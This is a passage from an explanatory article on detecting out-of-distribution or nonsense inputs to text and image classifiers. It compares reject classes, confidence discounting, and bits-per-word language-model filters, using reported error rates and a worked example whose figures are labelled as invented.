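| Newsgroup topics | 42.4% | 4.9% |
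| Question types (TREC) | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Film-review sentiment (SST) | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The differences matter in practice because most inputs are normal. If 100 of 10,000 inputs come from outside, the repaired sentiment classifier would correctly reject 90 of them but wrongly reject about 2,700 normal reviews. The question classifier would wrongly reject about 80 normal questions.

These networks were recurrent, but the outside texts were meaningful, and nobody searched for texts that would pass the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues also report that an extra reject class worked less well than an even spread of probability, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that the extra class worked best in their comparison. The results may differ because Gupta and colleagues tested their models on the kinds of nonsense used in training, while Hendrycks and colleagues used sources that the networks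 had never seen. In an image experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a classifier trained to reject noisy pictures quickly memorised the pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting anything else.

### Rejecting improbable text

A check that doesn't use the classifier's confidence would be harder for a fooling search to pass by accident. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues suggested discounting a network's confidence when the input is improbable, but they couldn't test the idea at the time. For a two-class network, a simple discount would mix the prediction with an even split. If the prediction for a suspicious input gets a weight of 0.2, a confidence of 99% becomes 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 60%.

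Later image models could make the estimate, but not reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one, PixelCNN++, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It assigned a higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs in about 84% of pairs. Training it to give lower probabilities to pictures from outside CIFAR-10 reduced that to about 24%.

For text, a language model supplies the estimate. An average per word, like the one used for dialogue replies, makes long and short texts comparable:

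bits per word = −(1/n) Σ_t log₂ P(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1)).

A word with a probability of 1/16 costs 4 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Text | Bits for each word | Average |
|---|---|---|
| the film was good | 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4 |
| good was film the | 10, 8, 12, 6 | 9 |
| the denouement was bathetic | 4, 16, 2, 18 | 10 |
| the idea was green | 4, 6, 3, 9 | 5.5 |

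A filter that rejects everything above 7 bits accepts the first sentence and rejects the scrambled version. It also rejects the third sentence, which is a meaningful criticism written in rare words. A limit high enough to accept the third sentence would also accept the scrambled one.

Correcting for how rare the words are can fix this false alarm. Suppose the four words of the first sentence would take 31 bits to encode based on word frequency alone. In their normal order they take 16 bits, 15 fewer because of the context. In scrambled order they take 36, which is 5 more than their frequencies predict. If the rare sentence would take 53 bits based on word frequency alone, its actual 40 bits is 13 fewer, so it now looks like real text.

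"The idea was green" passes the filter either way. If encoding its words by frequency alone would take 35 bits, using the context would also cut that by 13. The filter measures only how plausibly each word follows the words before it, and each of these words is a plausible continuation. A model that better accounts for meaning should give "green" a lower probability here, but a low probability alone can't distinguish nonsense from an unusual metaphor.

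Hendrycks and colleagues tested this kind of filter with language models trained on newspaper text. The models were quasi-recurrent, meaning they combined convolutions with a simple recurrent update. A limit on bits per word that rejected 90% of web text, such as emails and blogs, also rejected 48.5% of newspaper text. After the model was trained further to spread its next-word probabilities evenly on Wikipedia text, the share of newspaper text rejected fell to 0.98%. For a version that predicted characters, the share fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%, so it was still nearly useless as a filter.

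The web text was meaningful, so nearly all of those rejections would be false alarms for a classifier meant to read emails. A filter against nonsense would need a language model trained on every kind of text that users might reasonably enter, and the filter's error rates would have to be measured on both nonsense and unfamiliar writing. Even then, text that the language model rates as probable can make a bad answer likely, as natural inputs did in He and Glass's dialogue experiments.
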